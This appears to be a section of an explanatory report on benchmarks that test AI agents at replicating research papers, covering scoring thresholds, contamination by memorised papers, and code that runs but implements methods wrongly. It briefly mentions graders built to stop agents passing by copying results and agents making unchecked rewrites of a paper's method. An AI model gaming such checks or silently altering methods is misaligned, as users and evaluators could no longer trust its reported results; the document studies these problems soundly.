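The 13.98% figure isn't comparable to machine learning results. The papers cover 12 research areas, including electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials, biology and robotics. Agents have to use specialist simulation software, such as programs for designing antennas or calculating the properties of molecules. An agent can fail because it doesn't know how fine a simulation grid has to be, which has little to do with implementing a new loss function. It is a coincidence that the figure is so close to the 15% for papers without code in *RECLAIM*.

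The 13.98% also depends on a strict threshold, because a full replication needs a score above 90% (黄, 2026, *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*). GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on 13 tasks, though its average score was 59.08%. The benchmark has 3,168 requirements, or about 34 per task, so if they are weighted equally, an agent can fail at most three on a typical task and still achieve a full replication. Average scores could therefore rise considerably without adding many full replications.

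Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged about 58% on the same test. They fully replicated 11 and 12 papers, respectively, which is too small a difference to count as progress.

Some of the failed attempts produced code that ran but was wrong. 黄 describes GPT-6 Astra's attempt to reproduce a set of eight antennas for a mobile phone. Both simulations converged, and several results agreed with the paper. But the agent never applied one important dimension to the structure that the software simulated, although it had copied the value correctly into its parameter file. In another task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left out a square in a formula. The same kinds of error occur in machine learning code, and the best model available to the testers still made one of them here.

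UniPat AI's checks make it harder to pass by copying. According to 量子位, the grading system deletes everything the agent's program produced, disconnects the network, reruns the program from the beginning and counts only the regenerated results.

### How contamination affects a trend

Contamination distorts trends across model generations more than comparisons of models released at the same time. A public benchmark stays the same while each new generation is trained on more recent text, so newer models are more likely to have been trained on the papers, the code and discussions of the answers. This can raise scores even if the models' skills haven't improved.

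Testing an old and a new model on both public and fresh papers would give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the old model scores 30% on the public papers and 28% on the fresh ones, and the new model scores 60% and 45% (all invented). Its gain is 30 points on the public papers but only 17 on the fresh ones:

(60 − 30) − (45 − 28) = 13.

About 13 of the 30 points may then come from memory. This calculation assumes that the fresh papers are otherwise equally suitable for measuring both models' progress, which is hard to guarantee.

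In Replica, every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that the models saw less about these papers in training, and that newer experiments need more computing power, which makes it harder to design a good small version. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores can't distinguish between them. Remembering a paper would explain only part of an agent's success, because an agent that knows the published result still has to build a working experiment.

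Falck and colleagues also created 20 new tasks by moving a paper's claim to a different dataset or changing the claim. No published figure exists for these tasks, so an agent can remember the method but not the answer. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20, so it is unlikely that Faraday won only by remembering figures. However, Falck and colleagues never checked their grader against experts on such tasks.

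Benchmark builders can also keep tasks private. UniPat AI has published 12 of its tasks and kept 81 closed, which protects the grading rules but not the papers, which are already public. *RECLAIM* plans for a new set of papers every year. This reduces contamination but makes trends difficult to measure, because the new papers may be harder or easier than the old ones. To compare model generations, someone would have to run the older models on the new papers while those models are still available.

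### Why rising scores don't settle the question

No published study appears to have used the same grader across successive models to measure how often the code they write from papers runs but implements the method incorrectly. This can't be inferred from total scores, which can rise whether such errors become more or less common.

Suppose that under a rubric, programs that crash score 30% on average, programs that run but are wrong score 70%, and faithful programs score 90%. The table uses invented rates to compare an old agent with two possible successors.

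| Agent | Crashes | Runs but is wrong | Faithful | Average rubric score | Wrong, as a share of running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 25% | 15% | 49% | 63% |
| New agent A | 10% | 45% | 45% | 75% | 50% |
| New agent B | 20% | 15% | 65% | 75% | 19% |

Both new agents raise the rubric score from 49% to 75%. The gap grows from 25 to 45 percentage points with agent A and shrinks to 15 with agent B. Someone who uses the running programs without checking them would therefore be far safer with agent B, even though both agents have the same rubric score.

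RExBench (Edwards et al.), which ran three generations of Claude in the same scaffold, comes closest to measuring this change directly. The gap between the share of programs that ran and the share that were correct was 18 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 28 for Claude 4.5 Opus. A program that ran was about as likely to be wrong with the last model as with the first. This is weak evidence of a lasting pattern, because there were only 12 tasks and the last model was of a larger type than the other two. The results also provide little evidence about how well agents build a method from scratch.

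OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a related test from OpenAI, measures how well models diagnose faults. It contains 20 real problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, such as unexplained drops in performance and subtle implementation bugs. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the older GPT-5.2-Codex has the best score, 8.33%. GPT-5.4 Thinking was much better than the earlier models at machine learning competitions, so it had improved at building programs that perform well without a matching improvement at diagnosing faults. With 20 problems, the difference in scores on this test could be chance, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

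Other recent results also don't show whether newer model generations implement methods more faithfully. The stronger agents in *RECLAIM* made fewer unchecked rewrites, but the four models come from different companies and are not successive generations. High scores on FrontierCS 2 aren't evidence of faithfulness, because the benchmark doesn't require agents to follow the paper.

Researchers could measure the change with existing methods by giving several generations of one model the same recent papers and scaffold, recording which programs run, and checking those programs with equivalence tests or expert review. If a model did the grading, experts would also need to grade a sample of each generation's programs.
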